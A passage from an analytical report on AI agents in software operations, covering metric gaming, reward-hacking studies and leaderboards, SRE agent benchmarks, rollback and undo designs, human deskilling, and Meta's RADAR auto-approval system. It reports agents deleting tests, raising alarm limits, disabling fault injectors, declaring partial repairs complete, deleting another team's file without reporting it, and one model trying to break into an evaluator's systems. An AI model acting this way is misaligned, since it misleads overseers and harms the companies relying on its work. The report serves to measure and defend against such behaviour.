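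### A change that improves every metric and harms the shop

Suppose the shop asks an agent to increase the share of customers who complete the checkout. The agent removes the page on which customers confirm their size and address. Fewer customers give up halfway, and there are fewer errors because there are fewer pages. But more parcels contain the wrong size or go to an old address. Suppose also that the shop earns $10 on each order a customer keeps and loses $15 on each order that is returned.

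| | Old checkout | New checkout | When the shop can know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkouts started per day | 10,000 | 10,000 | Same day |
| Orders completed | 6,000 | 6,300 | Same day |
| Checkouts that fail with an error | 0.10% | 0.09% | Within the hour |
| Average time to check out | 70 seconds | 55 seconds | Within the hour |
| Orders returned for a refund | 5% | 12% | Up to 30 days later |
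| Daily profit | $52,500 | $44,100 | Up to 30 days later |

The pipeline does not roll back, because every metric it monitors has improved. The daily loop records the change as a success and may give the agent more freedom. The shop loses $8,400 a day, or about $250,000 over 30 days. A rollback at that point restores the old page within minutes, but it cannot bring back the parcels already shipped.

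The shop could catch this by keeping a random 5% of its customers on the old checkout for two months. These customers place about 300 orders a day. Distinguishing a 5% refund rate from a 12% one takes about 250 orders in each group, by the formula used for canaries, so one day's orders are enough. The shop still has to wait up to 30 days for the refunds. To react sooner, it needs an early sign of the same problem, such as customers writing within the hour to correct an address.

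Few companies could run a separate two-month comparison for each of 2,500 daily changes. A company could instead keep one group of customers on an older version of the whole shop, updated only with security fixes, to see whether the changes as a whole are doing harm. If they are, finding the change responsible would take a separate investigation.

### Gaming the measures

The agent in that example did what the shop asked. Other changes improve a measurement without improving anything else, and the risk of this grows once the organisation uses the measurement to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

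The revert rate, the share of changes that a team later cancels, is easy to distort. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 monthly changes are faulty and the team reverts them all, for a revert rate of 2%. The next month, the agent makes as many changes and as many are faulty, but it repairs 15 of them with new code, so the revert rate falls to 0.5%. Customers may be worse off, because repairing code usually takes longer than restoring the old version. Counting all faults, however they were repaired, prevents this distortion. The change failure rate has a similar weakness, since an agent that splits one faulty change into ten parts, nine of them harmless, cuts its failure rate for that work to a tenth.

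An agent with access to the checks has simpler options, such as deleting a failing test, raising an alarm's limit from 1% to 5%, removing an awkward graph from the dashboard, or writing code that catches an error and reports success. None of this requires hostile intent. If someone tells an agent to stop an alarm, changing the limit may be the shortest way to do it. Thurgood's policy addresses a human version of this problem by requiring a team to work on reliability if it stayed within its budget only because it had put errors in the wrong category.

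### How often agents cheat

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Recent tests show it is common, but the rate depends heavily on the model and on what the agent has read.

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a file store that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished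 without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too wide to be chance, but the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. The averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and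 never in the other 24 would score 4%, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating.

Instructions and examples can sharply raise the rate of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. A team that accepts code on tests alone works under much the same rule. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

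The habit also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results suggest a weakness in the daily loop, because restricting the agent that cheated may do little if its code, or the rejected pull request, stays where other agents can read it.

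The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where agents must find a hidden string of characters within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model cheated in some runs, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. A setup error made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, setting off a security alert.

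AISI also found that asking the agent is a poor way to detect cheating. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI used another language model to read the records of each run, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported from past benchmark runs, but also warns that its tool may have missed some.

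Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, drawn from public posts. A language model labelled 87 of them as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports show that such cheating happens outside laboratories, but not how often, because nobody has verified them and the number of agent runs that went well is unknown.

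### Protecting the measurements

The most direct remedy is to keep tests, alarm limits and dashboards in a separate codebase that coding agents have no permission to change, with a person approving every edit. Some tests should also be hidden from the agents, as StrongDM's scenarios are, so that the organisation can compare results. An agent that passes 99% of the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones has probably fitted its code to the visible ones. Hidden tests do leak, however. NIST describes agents solving tasks with information they were not supposed to have, so the organisation should replace its hidden tests regularly and search the agents' logs for attempts to find them.

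Independent telemetry comes from a source that the changed code does not control. The shop can compare the orders in its log with the payments in its bank's records. If the log shows 6,000 paid orders and the bank shows 5,900 payments, something is wrong even if the error rate is normal. The shop can also run a program that places test orders from outside. Google recommends artificial requests for services with little traffic, but warns that they cover only a small part of what users do. If real customers hit a fault that the test orders miss, the successful test orders can hide it by diluting the error rate.

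Guardrail metrics protect goals that the main metric leaves out. For the checkout change, the shop could have required that refunds, corrected addresses and complaints not rise while conversions improved. Each guardrail needs its own waiting time, since a refund rate measured after an hour is meaningless. People outside the team that owns the main metric should choose the guardrails, because that team has a reason to leave out the awkward ones. The list has to be short, because hundreds of guardrails would bring back the false alarms described earlier.

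A change designed to look healthy while it is monitored defeats this feedback loop, because every decision in the loop depends on the system's behaviour during monitoring.

Sampled human audits don't depend on telemetry. Someone picks released changes at random and reads them carefully, along with the tests and any alarms that the agent touched. Because the changes are picked after release, no agent can know which ones a person will read. Suppose an organisation makes 2,500 changes a day, of which 0.8%, or 20, involve cheating. An engineer who audits 25 changes a day, which is a full day's work at 20 minutes each, comes across a cheat about once every five days.

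Auditing a sample of changes is a reasonable way to estimate how common cheating is, though a poor way to catch individual cheats. If 300 changes, which take 12 days to read, contain no cheating that a careful reader could recognise, the true rate of such cheating is probably below 1%. A sample of 300 would be just as informative if the shop made 30,000 changes a day, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of changes. The shop can also adapt Efroni's method, which plants detectable opportunities to cheat in coding tasks so that a program can count how many agents take them. For example, it could leave an alarm limit writable in a rehearsal environment. Any agent that changed the limit would fail the test, and nobody would have to read its code to find out.

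## Controlled experiments: diagnosis and repair by AI agents and by people new to the code

Rollback works only if an earlier version is sound and the system can still run it. When a disk is failing, a supplier's service is down, or a latent fault has been in the code for months, a person or program has to diagnose the problem and repair it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a breakdown of serious incidents at a large cloud service from Ghosh and colleagues (2022). Code bugs, configuration bugs and faulty deployments caused 53% of the incidents, and rollback could presumably have ended many of those. The other 47% came from problems with dependencies, infrastructure, databases, networks and authentication, which restoring an earlier version would usually not fix.

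When nobody has read the code, either an AI agent or an engineer seeing it for the first time has to diagnose the problem. Researchers have run many experiments on agents and very few on people.

### How researchers test agents

Most of the experiments on agents use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built one with 90 problems. A typical problem runs like this:

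1. A program installs a demonstration application, such as a small social network, on Kubernetes, which is software for running services across many machines. It also generates artificial user traffic.
2. The program injects a fault. For example, it gives the service that handles user accounts the wrong network port, so other services can't reach it.
3. The agent reads metrics, logs and traces, and runs commands to inspect the system.
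4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares this with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis needs a score of at least seven ninths. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95% of the time.
5. The agent repairs the system. A program then checks that the fault has gone and that users' requests succeed.

Other benchmarks divide or score the work differently. The newest in the table comes from Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*.

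| Benchmark | What the agent works on | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIOpsLab (2025) | Live demonstration applications | Separate scores for detecting a failure, locating the faulty part, naming the cause and repairing it; a repair passes if every service is running afterwards |
| ITBench (2025) | Live applications | A repair passes when the alert clears |
| OpenRCA (2025) | Recorded telemetry from 335 failures, with no live system | Naming the root cause |
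| SREGym (2026) | Live applications, with unrelated disturbances | Correct diagnosis and working repair |
| SRE-Marathon (2026) | A live application with many overlapping faults | Grouping the alerts, finding the cause and repairing it in time |
| Incident-Arena (2026) | Live business applications | The service recovers, the repair lasts, and nothing else suffers |

The older scoring rules had loopholes. Clark and colleagues point out that an agent could pass eight of 18 ITBench repair problems by restarting programs in a loop, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. In both AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could also find the program that was injecting the fault and switch it off.

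OpenRCA has a different weakness, because it scores a lucky guess as highly as a sound investigation. Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also grades the steps between cause and symptom. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that this grading showed a large share of correct answers had no proper grounding. A company relying on an agent's diagnosis would want to see the evidence as well as the answer.

Building a specialised diagnosis agent may not help much. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that general-purpose models with simple tools outperformed purpose-built agents on OpenRCA. Better models don't remove every problem either. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that when five models were tested on the full benchmark, the most common kinds of mistake persisted from the weakest to the strongest.

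### Repairing without understanding, and understanding without repairing

Claude Code, running a model from early 2026, had the best overall result in SREGym. It diagnosed 73% of failures correctly, repaired 76%, and did both in 61% of runs. It also did both in 61% of runs on problems taken from the older benchmarks, but in 28% of runs on new kinds of failure. For instance, when a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and none suggested checking the disk.

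Brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to pursue the first odd thing they saw, even after finding evidence of the real cause. A company that releases thousands of changes a day would produce many such disturbances.

Agents sometimes repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. After a correct diagnosis, repairs succeeded 68–89% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. After a wrong one, they succeeded 22–62% of the time, because the agent recognised a familiar symptom or kept trying until something worked. Repairs made after a wrong diagnosis help recovery time, but they leave the company with a false account of why the system failed, which is a poor basis for preventing the next failure.

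Models can also diagnose a fault correctly but fail to repair it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) tested five models on several kinds of fault, including faults in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. The models identified the affected service in 88–100% of the DNS cases, but none proposed a valid recovery action in any of them. Benchmarks that test only diagnosis are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can get the service running again.

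### The newest results: agents that stop too early or change too much

Fu and colleagues tested ten models in autumn 2026 on 20 problems in an online-shop system, a business-management system and an imitation of the chat service Slack. Each agent had an hour. After the agent finished, a program measured errors and response times for three minutes while traffic continued. The program then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held, and checked that protected data was intact and that the agent had stayed within its limits.

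The best configuration passed 64.3% of its runs. Averaged over all settings for how long a model reasons, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the other eight models passed between 26% and 44%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so these scores may be out of date. The order of the top two is uncertain because there were only 20 problems, 13 of them in the same application.

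How the agents failed is more useful than the ranking. They usually found a correct first step within minutes (the median was 3.3), but on the 12 problems with more than one planted fault, many repaired only some of the faults:

| How much of the known repair the agent carried out | Runs | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 964 | 53% |
| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

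In 549 of the 595 partial repairs, the agent declared the job complete.

Across all 20 problems, agents carried out every step of the known repair in 1,638 runs, but 672 of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that needed cleaning up. Nearly all the other runs failed a safety check, typically because the agent kept adjusting settings after it had fixed them.

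Longer reasoning barely helped. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost of a run more than doubled. A company could probably gain more by requiring a fixed test under real traffic before an agent may close an incident, and by blocking further changes while that test runs.

These problems are closer to production than those in most benchmarks, but they are still easier than production work in several ways. The agent knows that something is wrong, and the researchers have confirmed that a repair exists. The agent never has to find a fault that has set off no alert, such as undercharged deliveries. The imitation of Slack has 45 services, whereas Netflix had more than 700 when it automated its canaries. However, an agent in production could ask an engineer for help, which would prevent some of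 these failures.

### When faults overlap

Most benchmarks inject one fault, or a few related ones, and then reset the system. Tian and colleagues injected about sixty faults in an hour, so around six were active at any time, far more than the average of 1.25 open incidents estimated earlier for a company with 30,000 changes a day. Some were plausible code changes that had passed the service's tests and gone through the normal release process, as an agent's faulty change might.

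An agent read the accumulated alerts every two minutes and could then restart a service, roll it back, change its configuration or write a patch. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, and a simple rule-based program with no AI reached that rate. With one of the two models, four methods left users with 24–51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had intervened.

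The repair figure probably understates agents' ability. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models than the best ones in Incident-Arena and limited each turn to 110 seconds. They also removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, but even the fastest method had a median repair time of nearly seven minutes, so agents had no chance to fix many of the faults. Still, having more faults in a run does seem to make agents do worse. One agent handled 17% of faults from start to finish in a run with five faults, 7% in a run with ten, and none in a run with about sixty. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

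### STRATUS: undo, then try again

If an agent's first repair often fails, it matters what state the failed attempt leaves behind. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around the rule that an agent must not leave the system worse than it found it. They call this rule transactional no-regression. It needs a measure of how bad things are, and STRATUS uses a weighted sum:

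severity = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights say how much each matters. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS then works in a loop:

1. The repair agent records the system's current state and severity.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands. No other agent may change anything in the meantime.
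3. It measures the severity again. If this is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.
5. If the failure remains, the repair agent tries a different plan, with up to nine retries.

Suppose the severity is 15 when the agent starts. If a plan raises it to 24 and then 30, STRATUS undoes the plan and the severity returns to 15. If another plan raises it to 22 but then lowers it to 11, STRATUS keeps the changes. Every completed attempt therefore ends at or below the severity at which it started, and so does any series of attempts.

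This guarantee covers only the state of the system between attempts, but customers also use the system during attempts, when the severity may have reached 30. It also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse and replaces some with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it, but Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that application data and outside effects remain a problem. The rule also protects only what the severity score measures, so STRATUS would keep a repair that stopped the online shop's checkout from crashing but also stopped it from charging for delivery.

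To find out how much undo contributes, Chen, Pan and colleagues ran three versions on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, all with the 2024 model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |

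Retrying without first undoing the failed attempt solved only one more problem than not retrying. The sample is small, and if undo made no difference, a gap as large as nine against three would still arise about one time in 20, so the evidence is only suggestive. Another reason for caution is that AIOpsLab's own agent, which has no undo, solved six of the 13 problems with the same model. Removing undo seems to have hurt STRATUS more than the lack of it hurt an agent designed to work without it.

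The results on ITBench are weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 repair problems, but it solved eight of those nine by restarting programs, which worked because the injected faults did not survive a restart. Chen, Pan and colleagues say that restarting might not work on real faults.

SREGym more recently compared STRATUS and Claude Code using the same 2026 model. STRATUS repaired 79% of failures without disturbances and 61% with them. Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo procedure, repaired 76% in both conditions. Stronger models may need less help from undo because their first attempts are better. The disturbances may also have interfered with STRATUS's check of whether a repair had worked, though Clark and colleagues did not test this. Undo still limits the harm from a bad repair, which success rates don't measure.

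### Automatic rollback against automatic fix forward

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that gives agents the same faulty changes and compares rolling back with fixing forward. SRE-Marathon comes close, but its agents chose between the two themselves. In two of its runs, a service had received a release with a bad label, and the right response was to roll it back. One agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two configuration changes and a patch before rolling back, and by then it was too late for the repair to count.

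*HerAgent* (2026) describes a parallel in a safer setting, where agents install the software that a coding project needs. Repairing the current step fixed most faults. Agents went back less often, but doing so was crucial when the cause lay in an earlier step, because repeatedly treating the latest symptom left the real fault in place.

These cases support trying rollback first when a recent release is the likely cause, but two runs and an analogy are too little evidence to estimate how much time it would save. To test this, researchers could use SRE-Marathon's faulty code changes, restrict one group of agents to rollback and another to writing patches, and compare recovery time, lost data and how often the fault returned.

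### People as the last resort

Skilled people still do much better than agents in at least one of these tests. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set 106 repair problems on live databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4%, while the best automated system managed 17.9%. The newest models would probably narrow the gap, because at least some of the systems used the older GPT-5.5. But the administrators presumably learned their skills by running databases themselves, and an engineer whose agents do that work gets less practice.

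The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, she argued, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operator now has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect trouble:

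- People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour.
- Skills and knowledge fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when the hard case arrives.
- An operator who has been running a process knows what state it is in, while one who takes over suddenly has to work that out under pressure.
- The first operators of an automated system learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors never will.

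She concluded that the most successful automation, which needs people least often, may require the greatest investment in training them. The argument applies closely to automatic rollback. If rollback handles the simple failures, the engineer on call sees fewer incidents, and those that remain are harder. Code that nobody has read makes them harder still, because the engineer lacks both recent practice and any memory of how that part of the system works.

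The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert gets worse through lack of practice, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. The best experiment so far concerns novices. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

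Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without, though the difference given in the paper, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who had worked without AI would outscore someone who had used it about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true d could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

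The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that recovery depends on. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug by running into more errors and solving them. Scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed it all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Those groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable people may simply have asked better questions.

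*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.4 items a minute without it, compared with 3.9 for those who had not asked. These groups were not randomly assigned either, and weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows that using AI can reduce what a person learns from an hour's work, but it doesn't show that an engineer would take longer to end an incident. The participants were mostly junior, the quiz came straight after the task, and the assistant was an older chat model rather than an agent. An engineer on call would also normally have AI to help diagnose the problem. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require less thought from the user, to reduce learning more, but they did not test this.

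The most relevant experiment would give engineers a failing system and compare how quickly they repair code written by agents and by people. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) covers only part of this comparison. It gives agents a follow-up task on code that either a person or an agent wrote, but it leaves out people working on agents' code because that would have required recruiting many developers. That omission matters because people still do most of the upkeep. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made 83% of later edits to files that AI had created.

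Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, either by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by training on a simulator. Software companies can use the benchmarks as a simulator. Every month, a company could inject the same kinds of fault into a rehearsal copy of its own system, ask on-call engineers to find them without an agent, and record how long it takes.

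## Observation at scale: Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

The largest published record of unreviewed changes at a working company comes from Meta, where a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) determines which changes can enter the shared codebase without a human reviewer. Such a record can show how often these changes cause trouble, which experiments with injected faults can't. When Adams and colleagues described RADAR in May 2026, it had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. On its busiest day it examined about 25,000. Merged changes still go through canary release and monitoring, so Meta's results depend on those later checks as well as on RADAR.

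### How RADAR decides

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. A codemod may follow a fixed rule or have a language model write each edit. Other changes come from RACER, Meta's AI agent for routine maintenance, which works from runbooks, stored prompts that each cover one kind of job, such as deleting unused code or repairing broken tests. People write the remaining changes, often with AI help.

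| Source | Does an AI reviewer read each change? | Which changes can qualify | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codemod with a fixed rule | No | All | People approve the rule once |
| Codemod with a language model | Yes | The safest 20% | People approve the set-up |
| RACER runbook | Yes | The safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | A clean record and a daily cap |
| Person | Yes | The safest 5% by default | An eligible role and a team with engineers on call |

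A change written by an AI system then goes through five steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and code that needs extra reviews.
2. **Diff Risk Score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and RADAR compares the score with the threshold for that source.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the edits and looks for safe signs, such as reformatting or removing unused code, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risky sign sends the change to a person.
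4. **Validation.** The change must pass deterministic checks, which always give the same answer for the same code.
5. **Delay.** RADAR waits for a set time before merging, and a person can still reject the change.

If code written by a person passes the checks, its author can merge it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. Code that passes a stricter set of checks can skip that later review too. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

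Each organisation within Meta can adjust the thresholds. One has effectively switched off the Diff Risk Score for automated sources and relies on the AI reviewer.

### Controls on each automated source

RADAR also checks each RACER runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, and people must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, which Adams and colleagues don't specify. The minimum matters because a short record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out an incident rate of 0.17%, the average in an older sample of Meta's changes, would take about 1,800 changes without an incident.

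Daily caps, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook, limit how many faulty changes can build up before anyone notices. If a runbook starts producing faulty changes and Meta takes three days to find out, a cap of 10 allows 30 of them, while a cap of 2,000 allows 6,000. Reverting 6,000 changes could be a large job, especially if later work builds on them.

Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code, and it can pause automation for any use that causes a safety incident. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, including "test", to keep agents from altering test infrastructure without human oversight. This filter is a weak protection against the test tampering described earlier, since a runbook with another name might edit the same files.

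### Predicting which changes are risky

The Diff Risk Score began as a way to let safe changes through during code freezes, such as the one around Black Friday. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on past changes at Meta, using investigators' findings about which ones had caused serious incidents. The simplest was a logistic regression based on features such as the change's size, the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same file. The best was a language model that read the change's title, test plan and edits. It learned to output 1 for a change that caused an incident and 0 for one that didn't, and the risk score was the probability it gave to 1.

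Abreu and colleagues then ranked 181,052 newer changes from 2023, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents.

| Share of changes held back, riskiest first | Incidents caught by logistic regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The score is useful for ranking changes, but the half ranked safest still accounted for 11.5% of the incidents. The model also does not cover configuration changes, which Meta (2025) names as another large cause of incidents. Meta was developing separate models for them.

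### Why the safety ratios don't measure the effect of review

Adams and colleagues report that people reverted the changes RADAR approved a third as often as other changes, and that these changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Differences this large in a sample this size can't be due to chance. But RADAR approves only the safest changes and people review the rest, so the two groups would have had different incident rates even if people had reviewed both.

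The 2023 data show how large this selection bias can be. Meta's normal process required peer review for those changes. About 0.04% of changes in the safest half caused incidents, compared with 0.30% in the other half. Sorting by risk therefore produced about an eightfold difference in incident rates under the same review policy. RADAR sorts further by favouring edits that don't alter what the software does, excluding sensitive code and barring runbooks with recent incidents. These filters could plausibly account for much of the remaining gap.

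A ratio like Meta's could appear even if removing review did harm. Suppose human review halves the number of incidents from every kind of change. Simple changes cause one incident per 10,000 with review and two without, while complicated ones cause 50 with review. If a company stops reviewing only the simple changes, it doubles the number of incidents they cause, but its unreviewed changes still cause incidents at 1/25 the rate of its reviewed ones.

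The same bias would affect a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed pull requests at Intercom. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the company's approval agent refuses large changes, so people review the harder work.

The revert ratio may also miss small faults in code that nobody reads, because someone usually has to notice a problem before reverting a change. The gap is much larger in incidents than in reverts, which also fits the idea that RADAR selects changes whose faults do little harm, although reverts and incidents measure different things.

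Adams and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates, so the ratios are hard to use. They also calculate RADAR's rates over all the changes it examined, including the 38% it did not merge. If all the incidents came from merged changes, the incident rate per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. It would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, if the rate for other changes stayed the same.

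If other changes still caused incidents 0.17% of the time, RADAR's 535,290 changes would have caused about 18 incidents, compared with about 910 at that rate. That would be an excellent record, but a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage each one did.

The totals also combine very different kinds of change, and the paper doesn't break down the results by source. RACER was merging only about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues studied it, so most of RADAR's changes probably came from codemods and people. The safety record could mostly reflect mechanical edits, so it doesn't establish an incident rate for code written by AI agents.

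Counting incidents across a whole organisation avoids this selection bias, because moving a change from one group to another doesn't alter the total. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports such counts for Meta's code freeze in winter 2023, when the company used a risk model to hold back only 16% of changes. Compared with the year before, 42% more changes went through and there were 52% fewer outages, or about two thirds fewer outages per change. This is good evidence that Meta could relax the freeze safely, although other things may have changed between the two winters. It isn't evidence about dropping review, because peer review remained part of Meta's process.

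### Would a human reviewer have caught the incidents?

Adams and colleagues come closest to answering this in a footnote. Experts examined every production incident, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". These changes mostly had no human reviewer, so this presumably means that no reviewer would have caught the faults.

This addresses the right question, and hindsight should make that verdict harder to reach, because a fault often looks obvious once someone has explained it. The finding is also plausible, because if RADAR removes the changes with visible problems, the remaining incidents may depend on production conditions that nobody could see in the code.

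But the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents, how the experts judged them or whether they agreed with each other. If there were 18 incidents and the experts judged that a reviewer would have caught none of them, the true share that review would catch could still be about 15%. The experts knew the outcome and presumably knew that RADAR had approved the changes. A stronger test would mix these changes with harmless ones and with faulty ones that people had approved, then ask engineers to review them all without knowing which was which, though it would still miss faults that never became incidents.

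### The threshold and the time saved

Meta also loosened the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from 25%. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues call this an improvement but give no earlier rate for comparison. They also say safety did not get worse, but the ratios they cite cover all 535,290 changes together. Separate incident rates for before and after the new threshold would have been more useful, particularly for the changes that qualified only under it.

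Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a reduction can't exceed 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

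Removing a queue for human reviewers should certainly save time, but how much is less clear, because simple changes would probably close faster under any system. Adams and colleagues tried to account for existing differences by comparing trends (difference-in-differences), but they don't publish the full model.

### The limits Meta acknowledges

Adams and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, its rules changed during the study, and the mix of eligible changes may have shifted. Teams can fix a fault without recording an incident, and they sometimes revert a change as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, investigators may blame the wrong one.

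RADAR may also have affected the changes it did not approve. It could have given reviewers more time for risky changes by taking easy work away from them. That would be a benefit, but it would lower the incident rate in the comparison group and make RADAR's ratio look worse. But removing safe changes from that group also raises its average risk, which makes the ratio look better. Adams and colleagues also refer to a network analysis that found the trade-off between efficiency and knowledge sharing favourable for now, but they don't include it.

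The results may not carry over to other companies. Meta has one large codebase, standard tools, extensive automated tests and years of incident data to train its risk model on. The PyTorch project, which develops a machine-learning library that began at Meta, has copied the design with a narrower rule. Its plan (PyTorch, 2026) allows automatic approval only for maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the affected files, because the system "is predicated on trust of the author". InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the open-source version is now in use. The rule keeps a trusted person responsible for each change, and a company loses that protection if it lets an agent submit changes by itself.

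### ARCTIC: authors approve their own changes

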